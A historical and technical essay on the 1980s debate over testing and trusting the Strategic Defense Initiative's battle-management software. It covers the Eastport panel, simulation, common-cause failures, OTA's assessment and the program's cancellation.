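SDIO officials also cited military precedents, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships against air attack. The United States has never fired hundreds of Minutemen at once, but it relies on them.

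The Eastport Study Group explained why this confidence is reasonable. If one type of missile has reached its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If the 80 percent figure is right and the missiles fail independently, almost certainly between 760 and 840 out of 1,000 would arrive. The United States also has bombers and submarines in case the Soviets find an answer to one kind of weapon.

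This calculation works for missiles because a realistic test of one missile tests what matters, which is whether individual missiles work. It does not carry over to software that coordinates a whole defense, which could fail everywhere at once in a way that testing one interceptor would not reveal. The Eastport group also thought heavy reliance on coordination could make a defense harder to trust than a missile force, and it wanted to reduce that reliance.

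Aegis is a closer match, because its software has to track many moving targets and assign weapons to them. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, put Aegis at about sixteen million lines of code. But a Navy crew can test Aegis at sea by firing at target drones, and programmers can correct what went wrong when the ship returns. Aegis also tracks only hundreds of targets, far fewer than a full Soviet attack would have contained.

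The paper's most striking example was Delta 180, an SDIO experiment in September 1986 in which a spacecraft found a rocket in space and destroyed it by colliding with it. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code for it in six months, and it worked the first time, which shows that a large program can succeed on its first real use. However, SDIO also launched the target, so the programmers knew what the spacecraft had to find.

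At the Stanford debate in December 1985, Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist on the Eastport panel, cited the banking system as a precedent, since nobody has ever tested it as a whole. Parnas responded by describing a fraud in which somebody printed a $38,000 check with one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The check went back and forth between the two banks for so long that the money was gone before any human noticed. Lipton replied that the banking system had not collapsed. That answer works for banks, which can absorb a loss of $38,000 and fix the problem afterwards.

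### Simulated attacks

Besides citing precedents, supporters needed a way to test the system before a war, and most of them relied on simulation. Commander Offutt, the SDIO official who received Parnas's resignation, told Mohr he was convinced that computer simulation could test the system realistically. McCarthy's letter contained a stronger promise, that simulated battles would be "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack". The Eastport group wanted very fast computers to run the actual battle software through huge numbers of different battles. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Pentagon would check its simulations against physical experiments, and testers could deliberately put errors into a program to see whether it recovered.

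The critics answered that a simulator contains only what its programmers thought of. For example, Richard Garwin described a countermeasure at Stanford in which the Soviets would fire old boosters as decoys and program their real missiles to stagger in flight, so that they resembled the decoys. The Soviets could also put warheads on a few of the old boosters so that the defense could not ignore them. Dave Caulkins, a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility who wrote up the debate, said that this countermeasure was new to him. A simulation programmer who had not heard of it either would have left it out.

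McCarthy's claim that a simulation can be harsher than reality assumes that attacks can be ranked from easy to hard, and that software which survives a hard attack will survive any easier one. As Parnas had pointed out, this is roughly true of bridges but not of programs. Software that copes with 300,000 simulated objects may still fail against 50,000 real ones if some of them move in a way that nobody programmed. Engineers can learn a lot by making a simulation harsher in ways they have thought of, such as adding warheads or losing satellites faster, but they learn much less about conditions they have overlooked.

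A simulation can also miss errors if its programmers and the programmers of the defense use the same intelligence reports. If those reports are wrong about how fast Soviet decoys slow down in the upper atmosphere, the simulated decoys will still match the battle software's assumptions, and the software will pass the test. Physical experiments can catch mistakes about the atmosphere or about American sensors, but the United States could not run experiments on decoys that the Soviets had kept secret or not yet built.

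The Heritage paper also argued that a simulation would be realistic because a program cannot tell whether its inputs come from an attack or from a device that imitates one. The software at issue could not tell the difference, so testing would not change its behavior. But the simulation could still misrepresent a Soviet attack.

### Good enough to deter

McCarthy wrote in his July notes, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." This reply differed from the others because it changed the purpose of the defense to deterrence.

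The shift toward deterrence had begun before Parnas resigned. In January 1985 a White House pamphlet described the technologies as having potential for "strengthening deterrence". The Eastport group quoted the pamphlet and did not expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect. It considered them sufficient if they stopped some warheads and made Soviet planners less certain of an attack's results. By 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, SDIO was proposing three phases. The first was to reduce Soviet planners' confidence, the second to protect many of the targets they would want to destroy, and only the third to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles.

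A certifier would have a much easier claim to assess under the first goal. Suppose Soviet planners would attack American missile silos only if they were at least 90 percent sure of destroying most of them. If they believed that the defense had a one-in-five chance of saving the silos, they could be at most 80 percent sure, and they would hold back. Software with a four-in-five chance of failing would not be trustworthy, but it would still have deterred the attack. The certifier would only have to show that an attacker could not count on the defense failing, not that the defense would work. A few successful intercepts and some good simulations might be enough to show that.

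If the defense is only meant to add to deterrence, Parnas's conclusion that nobody could know the software would work still holds, but it is no longer a decisive objection, because such a deterrent doesn't require anyone to know. The same reasoning helps with the Heritage Foundation's complaint that critics applied a "double standard" by trusting untested nuclear forces but not an untested defense. A defense that adds to deterrence should be held to the same standard as the missiles. Only a defense meant to replace them would need the extremely high confidence that Parnas asked for.

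Supporters who switched to the easier goal gave up the benefits of the harder one. To make the deterrence argument, they had to accept Parnas's point that a country cannot give up deterrence for a defense it does not trust. McCarthy called the balance of terror "a bad thing" and hoped SDI would end it. He thought a partial defense was worth having because it might save many lives if deterrence failed, but both sides would still be threatening each other with nuclear weapons.

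The argument also assumes that the Soviets would be as uncertain as the Americans. According to Bowyer, Parnas alluded at MIT to "someone named Walker", meaning a spy with a Pentagon security clearance. If such a spy told the Soviets about a fatal flaw in the software, their planners could be confident of success while Washington still thought they were in doubt. McCarthy fairly countered that the Soviets' own countermeasures would depend on programs that were hard to debug, and an attacker could not hold a full rehearsal either.

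"Good enough to deter" is a poor standard for certification because almost anything meets it. Bowyer recounts that in 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, argued that even a missile defense that did not work properly would make an adversary "think twice". It is hard to imagine a test result that would count against that claim. A government that relies on this argument should at least say how much uncertainty it expects the defense to create, and what else it could buy for the money.

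### Charges of bias

Both sides also questioned each other's motives. In a draft letter, McCarthy accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence in order to lend support to the anti-SDI cause", and added that "where there is a will to fail, obstacles can always be found." The charge about competence was an odd one to make against Parnas, who had worked for years on the A-7's software. McCarthy's own field was artificial intelligence and the theory of programs, and he admitted in his notes that he did not know about the other parts of SDI.

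Parnas told Offutt that SDIO would easily find experts who disagreed with him, because many people saw the program as a "pot of gold just waiting to be tapped". Danny Cohen, the chairman of the Eastport panel, told the Senate that critics had turned to software because progress in sensors and other technologies had weakened their earlier objections. Some critics may have done so, but Garwin was still raising the physical objections at Stanford later that month. Four years later, the Heritage paper called some of the critics' reliability standards "politically motivated".

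McCarthy was open about his politics in September, when he wrote that SDI should be done if it could be. He also expected that people "against the whole project" would not write the software. That is probably true, and it makes certification harder, because the people who know a system best will usually want it to succeed.

### The debate at MIT

In October 1985 the Boston chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility held a debate at MIT. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written a well-known book on the limits of computers, argued against Cohen and Charles Seitz. Jacky was in the audience, and the New York Times covered the event. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, began by explaining what the system would have to do. When he said that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed. Keeping many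 computers in agreement about fast-changing data is hard even when nobody is attacking them.

Like Parnas, Weizenbaum argued that the specification was unknown, but he also objected on moral grounds that SDI offered a technological solution to a moral problem. McCarthy replied in his September statement that moral progress had been so slow that almost the only moral problems people had even partly solved were those they could turn into technological ones. He gave contraception as an example.

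Cohen answered points from Parnas's essays and suggested that the size of the software might even become "an asset rather than a liability". He cited the space shuttle as a precedent for large, complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch right up to the last second, but the President cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a war.

Seitz argued that whether engineers could build the software depended mostly on how they organized the whole defense, and he outlined a hierarchy of fairly independent parts. Bowyer, who reviewed the video and later used it in his teaching, thought Seitz had not answered Parnas's argument about testing. The panel's written report, two months later, discussed that argument in more detail.

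The Heritage paper took the idea of independent parts much further. It said critics had imagined one enormous program in a central computer, when SDIO could use many small computers with separate programs. Its main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find a missile and crash into it with little central guidance. Private estimates put the whole system at 700,000 lines of code, including 100,000 to 200,000 for the interceptors' computers. Programs of that size would be far easier to write and test. If the Soviets destroyed or jammed a few satellites, the others would keep working.

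But the paper also claimed that when one small part failed, "the rest of the system will not fail with it". That is reasonable to expect when the cause is a broken component or an enemy weapon, but a mistake in a program that thousands of interceptors share could make them all fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. AT&T's switches failed this way eight months after the paper came out.

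## 1985: the Eastport panel's plan to make the system testable in parts

The Eastport Study Group met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and reported to SDIO in December. Its report was the best technical answer Parnas received, partly because the panel accepted much of what he had said. The panel agreed that software of this size would always contain errors. It expected no breakthrough in programming methods, and it told SDIO not to count on artificial intelligence, automatic programming or formal verification to solve the problem. It also conceded that nobody could test the whole defense at full scale except in a war.

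The panel noted that the same is true of offensive missiles, which planners trust anyway because each one flies separately. A full defense would need no more hardware than one branch of the offensive forces, but it would be harder to test because its parts would constantly exchange data and divide up targets.

The panel wanted a defense whose parts could work almost independently. It thought the choice of architecture, or how the sensors, weapons and computers are divided and connected, mattered much more than programming methods.

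### Weapons first, software last

SDIO's contractors had carried out ten design studies earlier in 1985. The ones the panel reviewed all followed a model from the Fletcher study, in which every sensor and weapon has all the information that might be relevant to it. The Fletcher team had offered the model as an ideal and had warned against adding the software last. The contractors nevertheless planned everything around the sensors and weapons, expected battle management to make up less than five percent of the cost, and assumed they could add the software quickly at the end. The panel judged that their designs had enough weapons in the right places but were not feasible, because the software would be too sophisticated to write successfully or test adequately.

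Software's small share of the cost made it look cheap, which would tempt designers to save on weapons by writing cleverer software. The panel wanted SDIO to buy extra hardware to keep the software simple, but it saw why SDIO might not listen. An engineer who proposes a clever program can say how many dollars it will save, while a programmer who thinks it too complicated can offer only a professional opinion. In 1969, Licklider had been in much the same position as that programmer.

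### Battle groups

The panel's design resembled a military chain of command. A few satellites within several hundred kilometers of one another would form a battle group, whose membership would change as their orbits carried them apart. The group's computers would combine sensor readings perhaps every ten milliseconds to track the missiles below. The group would send a summary to a higher level, which might update its wider picture once a second. This can work because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals. Details of what is happening 8,000 kilometers away are also of no immediate use in operating a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometers.

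Nor would the defense need one perfectly consistent record of everything. A bank does, according to the panel, because the loss of even the smallest transaction makes its accounts wrong. A satellite that loses its data can rebuild them from the next sensor readings. (This sits oddly with Lipton's use of the banking system, at Stanford the same month, as an example of a system made of autonomous parts.)

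Without tight coordination, two satellites will sometimes shoot at the same missile while another gets away. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, satellites choosing their own targets needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated force to destroy the same number of missiles. That figure must depend on how the satellites choose, because if 100 satellites each fired one perfect shot at random among 100 missiles, about 37 missiles would escape. The extra shots would be expensive, since each would require about ten more weapons in orbit. The panel estimated that only about a tenth of the orbiting weapons would be within range of a typical Soviet launch area. Even so, a fifth more hardware would be worth buying to get a defense that people could test.

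SDIO seems to have liked the idea. According to the Arms-Discussion Digest account of the Stanford debate, Major Simon Worden, science adviser to SDIO's director, said that battle management could be done if the elements were independent. Lipton went further than the panel's report and suggested no battle management system at all, only autonomous platforms that might send one another advice. He did not think the Fletcher design could work, and he agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of it.

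Parnas replied that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever people call it. He also argued that the platforms would have to interact, because the problem was so hard that the defense would need all the information it could get.

The panel's argument works well for the boost phase, because the targets are bright and the missiles have not yet released their warheads and decoys. It works less well for midcourse, where the panel itself wanted some coordination to predict where the warheads would come down and thin out any large group heading for the same area before it overwhelmed the terminal defense. The panel expected this to reduce substantially the number of warheads that got through, but admitted that such coordination would be difficult to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulation. The panel's main idea therefore could not make some of the most useful coordinating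 software testable.

### Three ways to test

The panel proposed three methods of testing. The first, which followed from the design, was to test each platform or battle group separately and, if each one worked, infer that the whole system would work.

The second was very large-scale simulation. The panel knew that a simulator can be wrong, so it wanted several of them, independent groups to check them, and "red teams" to invent attacks. It also wanted some simulators outside SDIO's planned central test facility, because results from a closed facility would convince fewer people. But it asked that all the simulators use the same models, so that they would give similar results for similar inputs. Comparing those results would help engineers find a programming error in one simulator, but not a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys that all of them shared.

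The third method, in-line testing, would use the deployed system. Operators would send simulated data to a battle group's real sensors in orbit, let the real computers run the battle, and simulate the effects of the weapons. They could repeat this for years, and after every software change. Safeguard's engineers had similarly fed artificial radar echoes into a working site, but the panel wanted to test across a network of satellites and continue after deployment.

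In-line testing would improve on laboratory testing because it would exercise the actual computers and radio links, with their actual delays and faults. It could also show that a recent update had broken something, and it would give programmers some of the long period of use and repair that Parnas said battle-management software would never have. But the attack would still be simulated, and the enemy's behavior would be only as realistic as the simulation.

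It took SDIO a long time to be able to run such tests. In July 1990 GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a House subcommittee that SDIO still had to settle the system's architecture and test the whole system in real time with actual hardware and software (GAO 1990).

### Sixteen hits in twenty tests

The panel gives the example of a missile that hits in 16 of 20 tests, but twenty tests are too few to show that its true success rate is close to 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent, so if the country launched 1,000 of these missiles, planners should be prepared for anywhere from about 560 to 940 to hit. Eighty hits in 100 tests would narrow the interval to about 71 to 87 percent.

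Planners can tolerate this uncertainty if one missile's failure does not make another's more likely. Even if the true success rate is only 56 percent, at least one of two missiles aimed at the same target will arrive about 81 percent of the time, since both fail only 19 percent of the time (0.44 × 0.44). A defense could likewise make up for mediocre interceptors by firing more of them. So the panel was right that testing one part can show a great deal about the whole, provided the parts fail independently.

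### One flaw in a hundred interceptors

Interceptors that never exchange a message can still suffer a common-cause failure if they run the same program. If 100 interceptors each have an 80 percent chance of hitting their target and fail independently, the average number of hits is 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The result will nearly always be between 70 and 90. If there is also a 5 percent chance that their shared program has a flaw that would disable every interceptor in a real attack, the average falls only to 76, but the variance becomes 0.95 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 80², or about 319, so the standard deviation rises to about 18.

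Even the average of 76 hits understates how much the outcome can vary, because there is a 19 in 20 chance of about 80 hits and a 1 in 20 chance of none.

Tests of single interceptors may never reveal the flaw. For example, the program might have room to track 1,000 objects and stop working when it meets one more. A test with one target would never trigger this, so the testers could fire all 100 interceptors one at a time and get about 80 hits whether or not the flaw was there. The result would give them no reason to change their estimate of 5 percent. The panel recognized this kind of error, noting that an operating system may work perfectly under a light load and then fail when a heavier one produces an unexpected combination of delays. In-line testing could catch the tracking flaw if the simulated attack included more than 1,000 objects, but it would not catch a flaw that only some unknown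 Soviet decoy would trigger.

Herbert Lin raised the problem in September 1985, before the panel reported, when he objected on the RISKS mailing list to a table of reliability figures because it assumed that platforms fail independently. Martin Moore, who had made the table, agreed and calculated a new one, which appears in *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985). He imagined 100 platforms, one of them already disabled by a fault such as a new way for enemy missiles to escape detection. If the fault has a 70 percent chance of disabling each of the other platforms, there is only about an even chance that 30 or more will still work. If the figure is 90 percent, there is about an even chance that 10 or more will.

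Moore could not say how common these failures were compared with independent ones. Engineers can use the failure records of similar parts to estimate how often an electrical part will break, but they have no comparable record for a design mistake nobody has noticed or a trick the enemy has not yet used. My 5 percent above is therefore only an illustration, and a certifier could not replace it with a measured number.

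The same doubt applies to the layers of the defense. Three layers that each stop 90 percent of the warheads reaching them would let through 10 out of 10,000. At Stanford, Parnas pointed out that this multiplication is valid only if the layers are statistically independent, which nobody had shown and which he thought was probably false. If there were a 5 percent chance that one mistake would disable all three layers, the average number getting through would rise from 10 to about 510, because all 10,000 would get through when that happened.

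A 1 in 20 chance of total failure might be tolerable in a defense that only adds to deterrence, but the panel did not settle whether that was the goal. When Lin and Parnas wrote to *Science* criticizing the panel's report, Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy had not been their job. That was fair, but a certifier using the panel's testing method would still not know what standard the system had to meet.

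### Software from several vendors

The panel's answer to shared errors was diversity. Different companies would build different platforms, with their own hardware and software, so that an error in one company's program was unlikely to appear in another's. Lipton joked at Stanford that the KGB could write the software for one of the platforms.

Suppose five companies each supply 20 of the 100 interceptors, and each company's program has its own 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

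| 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit | Average hits | Standard deviation | Chance that a software flaw disables all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal flaw, independent failures | 80 | 4 | None |
| One program, 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw | 76 | 18 | 1 in 20 |
| Five programs, each with a separate 5 percent chance | 76 | 9 | About 1 in 3 million |
| Five programs, 5 percent chance of a fatal mistake they all share | 76 | 18 | 1 in 20 |

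Diversity does not reduce the average loss, and it raises the chance that at least one company's program has a fatal flaw to about 23 percent. But with such a flaw, the defense would usually lose a fifth of its interceptors instead of all of them. This is a very large gain for ordinary programming slips, such as a wrong comparison sign or a table that is too small. Copies of a single AI model cannot offer this gain because they all run on the same learned weights.

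The last row of the table shows that diversity cannot correct an error in the shared specification. Five companies given the same wrong description of Soviet decoys can write five excellent programs that all shoot at the wrong objects. This was Parnas's objection about the specification, and hiring more programmers does not answer it. The panel hoped to improve the specification by building several prototypes, testing them against simulated attacks and revising them. That would expose many gaps and contradictions, but it would reveal a mistake about the enemy only if someone on the American side had thought of the right alternative.

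The panel also wanted the companies' platforms to share one set of communication rules, so that new sensors and weapons could be added easily, and it insisted on central control over permission to fire. A mistake in either could affect every platform, however different their programs were. The panel suggested formally verifying the software that released the weapons and, above all, keeping it simple.

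Programmers working separately might also make the same mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The panel recognized this risk when it discussed having several teams write programs to one specification and comparing the answers. It recommended larger experiments to measure how strongly the teams' errors were correlated, and said a high correlation would be an argument against the technique.

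## 1987 to 1993: the congressional assessment and the end of the program

Congress wanted its own answer to the question Parnas and the Eastport panel had argued over. In its funding law for fiscal year 1986, it ordered its science advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive a Soviet attack. The accompanying report included a specific request for an analysis of the software.

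OTA put people from both sides on its advisory panel. The members included Parnas and Seitz, who had debated each other at MIT, as well as Garwin, Vyssotsky, John Shore and O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, who had become SDIO's chief scientist by the time the study came out. The conclusions were OTA's alone, and panel members did not have to endorse them. OTA also held a workshop on the software in January 1987. The participants who had built large systems, including Safeguard and telephone switches, all agreed that nobody should start writing the software without a clear statement of what the defense had to do.

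Congress received a classified version of OTA's report in August 1987, and the public version followed in May 1988. The Pentagon refused to release the last three chapters, on Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself. The public could therefore check OTA's reasoning about software but not its full analysis of what the enemy might do.

### A "significant probability" of failure

The study's seventh finding was that the defense would have "a significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA said "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, but gave no number. It added that the software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and it did not expect programming methods to improve fast enough to change this.

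OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance. For example, a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. OTA admitted that the figure was arbitrary. It is also lenient, because a defense that let 8,000 of the 10,000 warheads through would not count as a catastrophic failure. Parnas offered OTA a different definition, under which a defense could fail catastrophically even without a war, if the country relied on it and then discovered a major flaw that left the country defenseless.

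The finding is more modest than Parnas's claim that nobody could ever trust the software. OTA extrapolated from experience with other large systems and acknowledged that simulations would provide some evidence. Repeated failures in simulated battles would show that the software was not dependable. Success would justify some confidence, but nobody could measure how much.

SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They again cited Minuteman and Aegis as systems deployed without complete testing. But *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989), a study that SDIO commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, started from the premise that nobody could carry out full-scale operational testing in the usual way. It described the technology for testing large, distributed, real-time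 software as still at a very early stage, and warned that testing cannot make unreliable software reliable.

SDIO also appears to have put little money into these problems. By June 1987 it had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. OTA classified 28 percent of this as spending on simulations and simulation technology, but only about 1 percent as spending on new software engineering methods and another 1 percent on fault tolerance. Other agencies paid for some joint projects, so the total was probably somewhat higher.

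### Three measures that do not settle trust

Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before failing. For a new machine, they estimate this from the records of its parts, usually assuming that the parts fail at random and independently. Software does not fail at random, and a failure in one part often causes failures in others. Correcting an error also changes the program, so the old failure record no longer describes it.

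Suppose the battle-management software ran for 10,000 hours in peacetime and failed ten times, or once every 1,000 hours on average. That average would be almost useless for predicting what would happen in an attack, because none of the 10,000 hours included one. The estimate it gives for a half-hour attack, about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, assumes that failures would occur randomly at the peacetime rate. The average would also give a misspelled message the same weight as a collapse of the whole defense.

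OTA noted that recent research had found a way to calculate a meaningful average for software, provided that testers could describe the expected inputs statistically. For a missile defense, they would have to know how likely each kind of Soviet attack was.

Counting errors does not settle the matter either. The Bell Laboratories engineers who wrote to Congress estimated that software had about one error per thousand lines when it first joined the telephone network. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would start with 10,000 errors, yet the telephone network ran well on software of this kind. On the other hand, a program with only one error could be useless if every real attack triggered it. Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions". He said that what mattered was whether anyone could find all the serious errors before the software went into use, and he thought nobody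 could.

Testers also cannot try every possible input. Shore's calculator test would take 1.3 billion years at one sum per second. A computer that checked a billion sums per second could finish in about 15 months. But if the program added three numbers instead of two, the same computer would need about 250 million years, because each pair could be combined with any of 200 million third numbers.

### Why people trust the software they use

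People trust pocket calculators even though nobody has tested one exhaustively. OTA identified seven reasons people trust software. Five concern the software's history and surroundings, and two concern how its makers designed and built it.

The most important source of confidence in a system is extensive use, preferably including some abuse. A driver whose car starts on cold, wet mornings expects it to start on a mild one. Telephone users have seen calls get through on very busy days and when major lines were down. Simulated use inspires less confidence, and OTA pointed out that nobody would license a pilot who had spent many hours in a flight simulator but had never flown a plane. A missile defense would be used only in simulation until a nuclear war.

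It also helps if the software works in a predictable environment. Telephone engineers can forecast how many calls a switching center will get at any hour, and they choose the signals that the equipment uses. People who cheat the telephone company generally want the network to keep working. A missile defense would face an enemy trying to destroy it, with countermeasures that the defense's designers might not see until the war began. The designers also would not know exactly how the nuclear explosions would affect the system.

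People also accept software when its failures do little harm. A caller who is cut off can dial again, and a word processor that loses documents is tolerable if it keeps backup copies. Unlike the other reasons, this is not evidence that the software works, but it reduces how much evidence people need before they use it. In a nuclear war even a minor failure could let a warhead through, so people would need a great deal of evidence before relying on a missile defense.

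Changing requirements make software harder to trust. While programmers were writing the combat software for the first DD 963 destroyer, the Navy added a requirement for active electronic warfare, then removed it a year later. On the maiden voyage, the captain reported that software deficiencies kept the ship from doing its job. OTA thought the changes were probably only part of the cause. The Soviet Union would partly control how often SDI's requirements changed, since programmers would have to respond to each new countermeasure. Large programs can reach a point where each round of changes adds more errors than it removes, and programmers then have to start again.

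Experience with similar systems is another good reason to trust a new one. NASA's programs for calculating which way an unmanned spacecraft is pointing had 50,000 to 125,000 lines and had to be ready before launch and work when needed. Programmers were confident that they would, because each program reused much of an earlier one and the method of calculation was well known. Safeguard's designers could also learn from a line of air and missile defenses going back to the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. But those earlier defenses offered little guidance on the boost phase or early midcourse.

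A simple design makes it easier to argue convincingly that each part of a program does what it should. But even precautions against failure can complicate a design. The space shuttle, for example, carried four identical computers and a fifth with a different program as a backup. NASA postponed one of the first launches 20 minutes before lift-off because the backup could not synchronize with the other four.

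The last reason is disciplined development, which on a large project means that a committee approves every change and everyone works from the same versions of the documents and programs. Discipline becomes harder as programs grow. The computer scientist Jim Horning suggested that a new set of problems becomes dominant each time software grows tenfold. Estimates for SDI's battle-management software ranged from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems.

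The table shows how OTA applied these seven reasons to three systems.

| Reason for trust | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long use, including some abuse | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap failures | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that change little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experience with similar systems | Yes | Yes | No |
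| Simple design | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

OTA did not weight these reasons, so five "no" answers do not give a probability of failure. But the Safeguard column shows the limits of good engineering. Safeguard had stable requirements, predecessors and a disciplined project, but it still lacked the first three reasons. Any defense against a large nuclear attack would lack them too, however good its programmers were.

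The NASA programs qualify Parnas's argument in an important way. They also had to work the first time, but people had good grounds for trusting them beforehand, because the motion of a spacecraft is predictable and most of each new program was a variation on an old one. So a program that can't be tested under fully realistic conditions can still be trusted if other evidence can replace the test. SDI lacked most of that other evidence as well.

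Some developers who took neither side suggested trying to build the software, but being ready to abandon it if they could not show that it was trustworthy. They would begin with the parts familiar from earlier missile defenses, then test realistically at every stage before adding more. This plan would be sensible only if the government were able to stop. OTA noted that the country would have to keep its other options open in the meantime, which could be expensive.

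### A smaller goal in three phases

By the time the study appeared, SDIO was planning something much less ambitious than Reagan's speech had suggested. It told OTA that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. But Reagan had said in August 1986 that the research was aimed at "protecting people, not missiles" and that this was his highest priority.

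The table gives more detail on SDIO's three proposed phases. The dates are OTA's own, and it considered them very optimistic.

| Phase | Main additions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| I, about 1995 to 2000 | Hundreds of satellites carrying small rockets, plus interceptors on the ground | Make Soviet planners less sure of an attack's results |
| II, about 2000 to 2010 | Better sensors, more interceptors and ways to tell warheads from decoys in space | Prevent the Soviets from destroying many military targets |
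| III, about 2005 to 2015 | Ground-based lasers with mirrors in orbit | Eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles |

OTA expected Phase I to stop between a few and "a modest fraction" of Soviet warheads. SDIO hoped to save more targets with those interceptions through a tactic called adaptive preferential defense, in which computers choose during the battle which targets to protect. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 missile silos, one at each of 500 silos and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it picks warheads at random, it stops half of them. About 250 of the silos facing one warhead survive, but only about 62 of those facing three, because all three warheads must be stopped, so about 312 silos survive in total. If the defense first protects the 500 silos facing one warhead, its other 500 interceptors can save 166 of the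 silos facing three, for a total of 666.

The tactic more than doubles the number of surviving silos without any extra weapons, but the software must predict where each warhead will land and identify which objects are decoys. The Eastport panel had warned against this kind of trade-off, in which more sophisticated software replaces additional weapons. The tactic would also do little for cities, since saving a third or half of the points under attack in a city would probably not save the city.

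In other respects, Phase I needed simpler software than the full defense. Its satellites would attack missiles before they released their warheads, so the satellites would not have to sort through hundreds of thousands of objects in midcourse. They would also be so far apart that two would rarely have the same target in range. OTA still could not rule out a catastrophic failure with much confidence, but it thought the risk "might seem acceptable" for a system that would have little effect on the balance of power. It also noted that political leaders might accept software that had passed every available peacetime test, on the argument that this was enough to deter an attack.

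Phase I would lose much of its value as the Soviets built faster missiles and better decoys. The later phases were supposed to restore that value, but nobody knew whether they would work. SDIO wanted to commit to Phase I with only a "partial understanding" of the next phase. OTA wrote that deploying Phase I in the mid-1990s would require "an act of faith" that the lasers of Phase III would eventually prove feasible.

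### The plans change again

In September 1987 the Secretary of Defense approved work to demonstrate Phase I of the system. The President was to decide in 1993 whether to deploy it, and would first have to certify to Congress that the system would remain effective in a war and fulfill its mission. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990), Phase I would cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion, and SDIO would not have tested the entire system together by 1993. GAO advised Congress not to fund full-scale development of any part of Phase I until SDIO had settled on a design and run such tests. In a 1991 statement to a House subcommittee, GAO recalled that SDIO had been willing to support the President's decision with far less information about performance than it had originally thought necessary.

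By then the design had changed again. In April 1989 Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense, endorsed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small, largely independent interceptors in orbit. Some officials called it the program's last hope, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?*. SDIO formally added it in January 1990. This reduced, changed or removed the need for the other space-based parts of the 1988 design, according to GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture*. SDIO expected Brilliant Pebbles to lower the cost of the first phase to about $55 billion. The interceptors' independence also fit the Eastport panel's advice, although cost seems to have mattered at least as much.

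On January 29, 1991, President Bush gave the program a new purpose. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* says the resulting plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), combined ground-based defenses for the United States, ground-based defenses against shorter-range missiles abroad, and interceptors in space. GPALS was meant to defend against a limited or accidental attack, which would put a much lighter load on the software than a full Soviet attack. But it also required another redesign, and GAO argued that SDIO could not effectively test a system whose design kept changing. The government postponed the 1993 decision, and GAO urged SDIO to use the delay to settle the design and plan thorough tests of the whole system.

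On May 13, 1993, Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, announced the end of the "Star Wars" era and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Defense against shorter-range missiles became the first priority, followed by defense of the United States. The country had spent more than $30 billion on SDI, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). Brilliant Pebbles had already become a technology demonstration that January. It had cost nearly $1.1 billion since October 1989, according to a Department of Defense audit. The Pentagon ordered the program's contractors to stop work in December.

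### What ended the program

Shuger made the strongest claim for the critics' influence while SDI was still running, suggesting in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* that OTA might already have defeated the program. However, OTA had also questioned the weapons, the sensors and the satellites' ability to survive an attack, so even if Shuger was right, the objections to the software would deserve only part of the credit. The Pentagon also kept pursuing a large space-based defense for years after OTA's study appeared.

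Later accounts mostly attribute the program's end to causes other than software. Lang (2018), in *SMDC History*, an Army account, writes that the collapse of the Soviet Union "sealed the fate" of Star Wars. SpaceNews attributes the cuts to the reduced threat and to technologies, mainly in space, that were not mature enough to deploy. In Arms Control Wonk's *SDI RIP* (2013), Michael Krepon blames political, technical and cost constraints. Baucom (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, cites opposition in Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. Krepon's "technical" constraints could include software, but none of these accounts singles it out.

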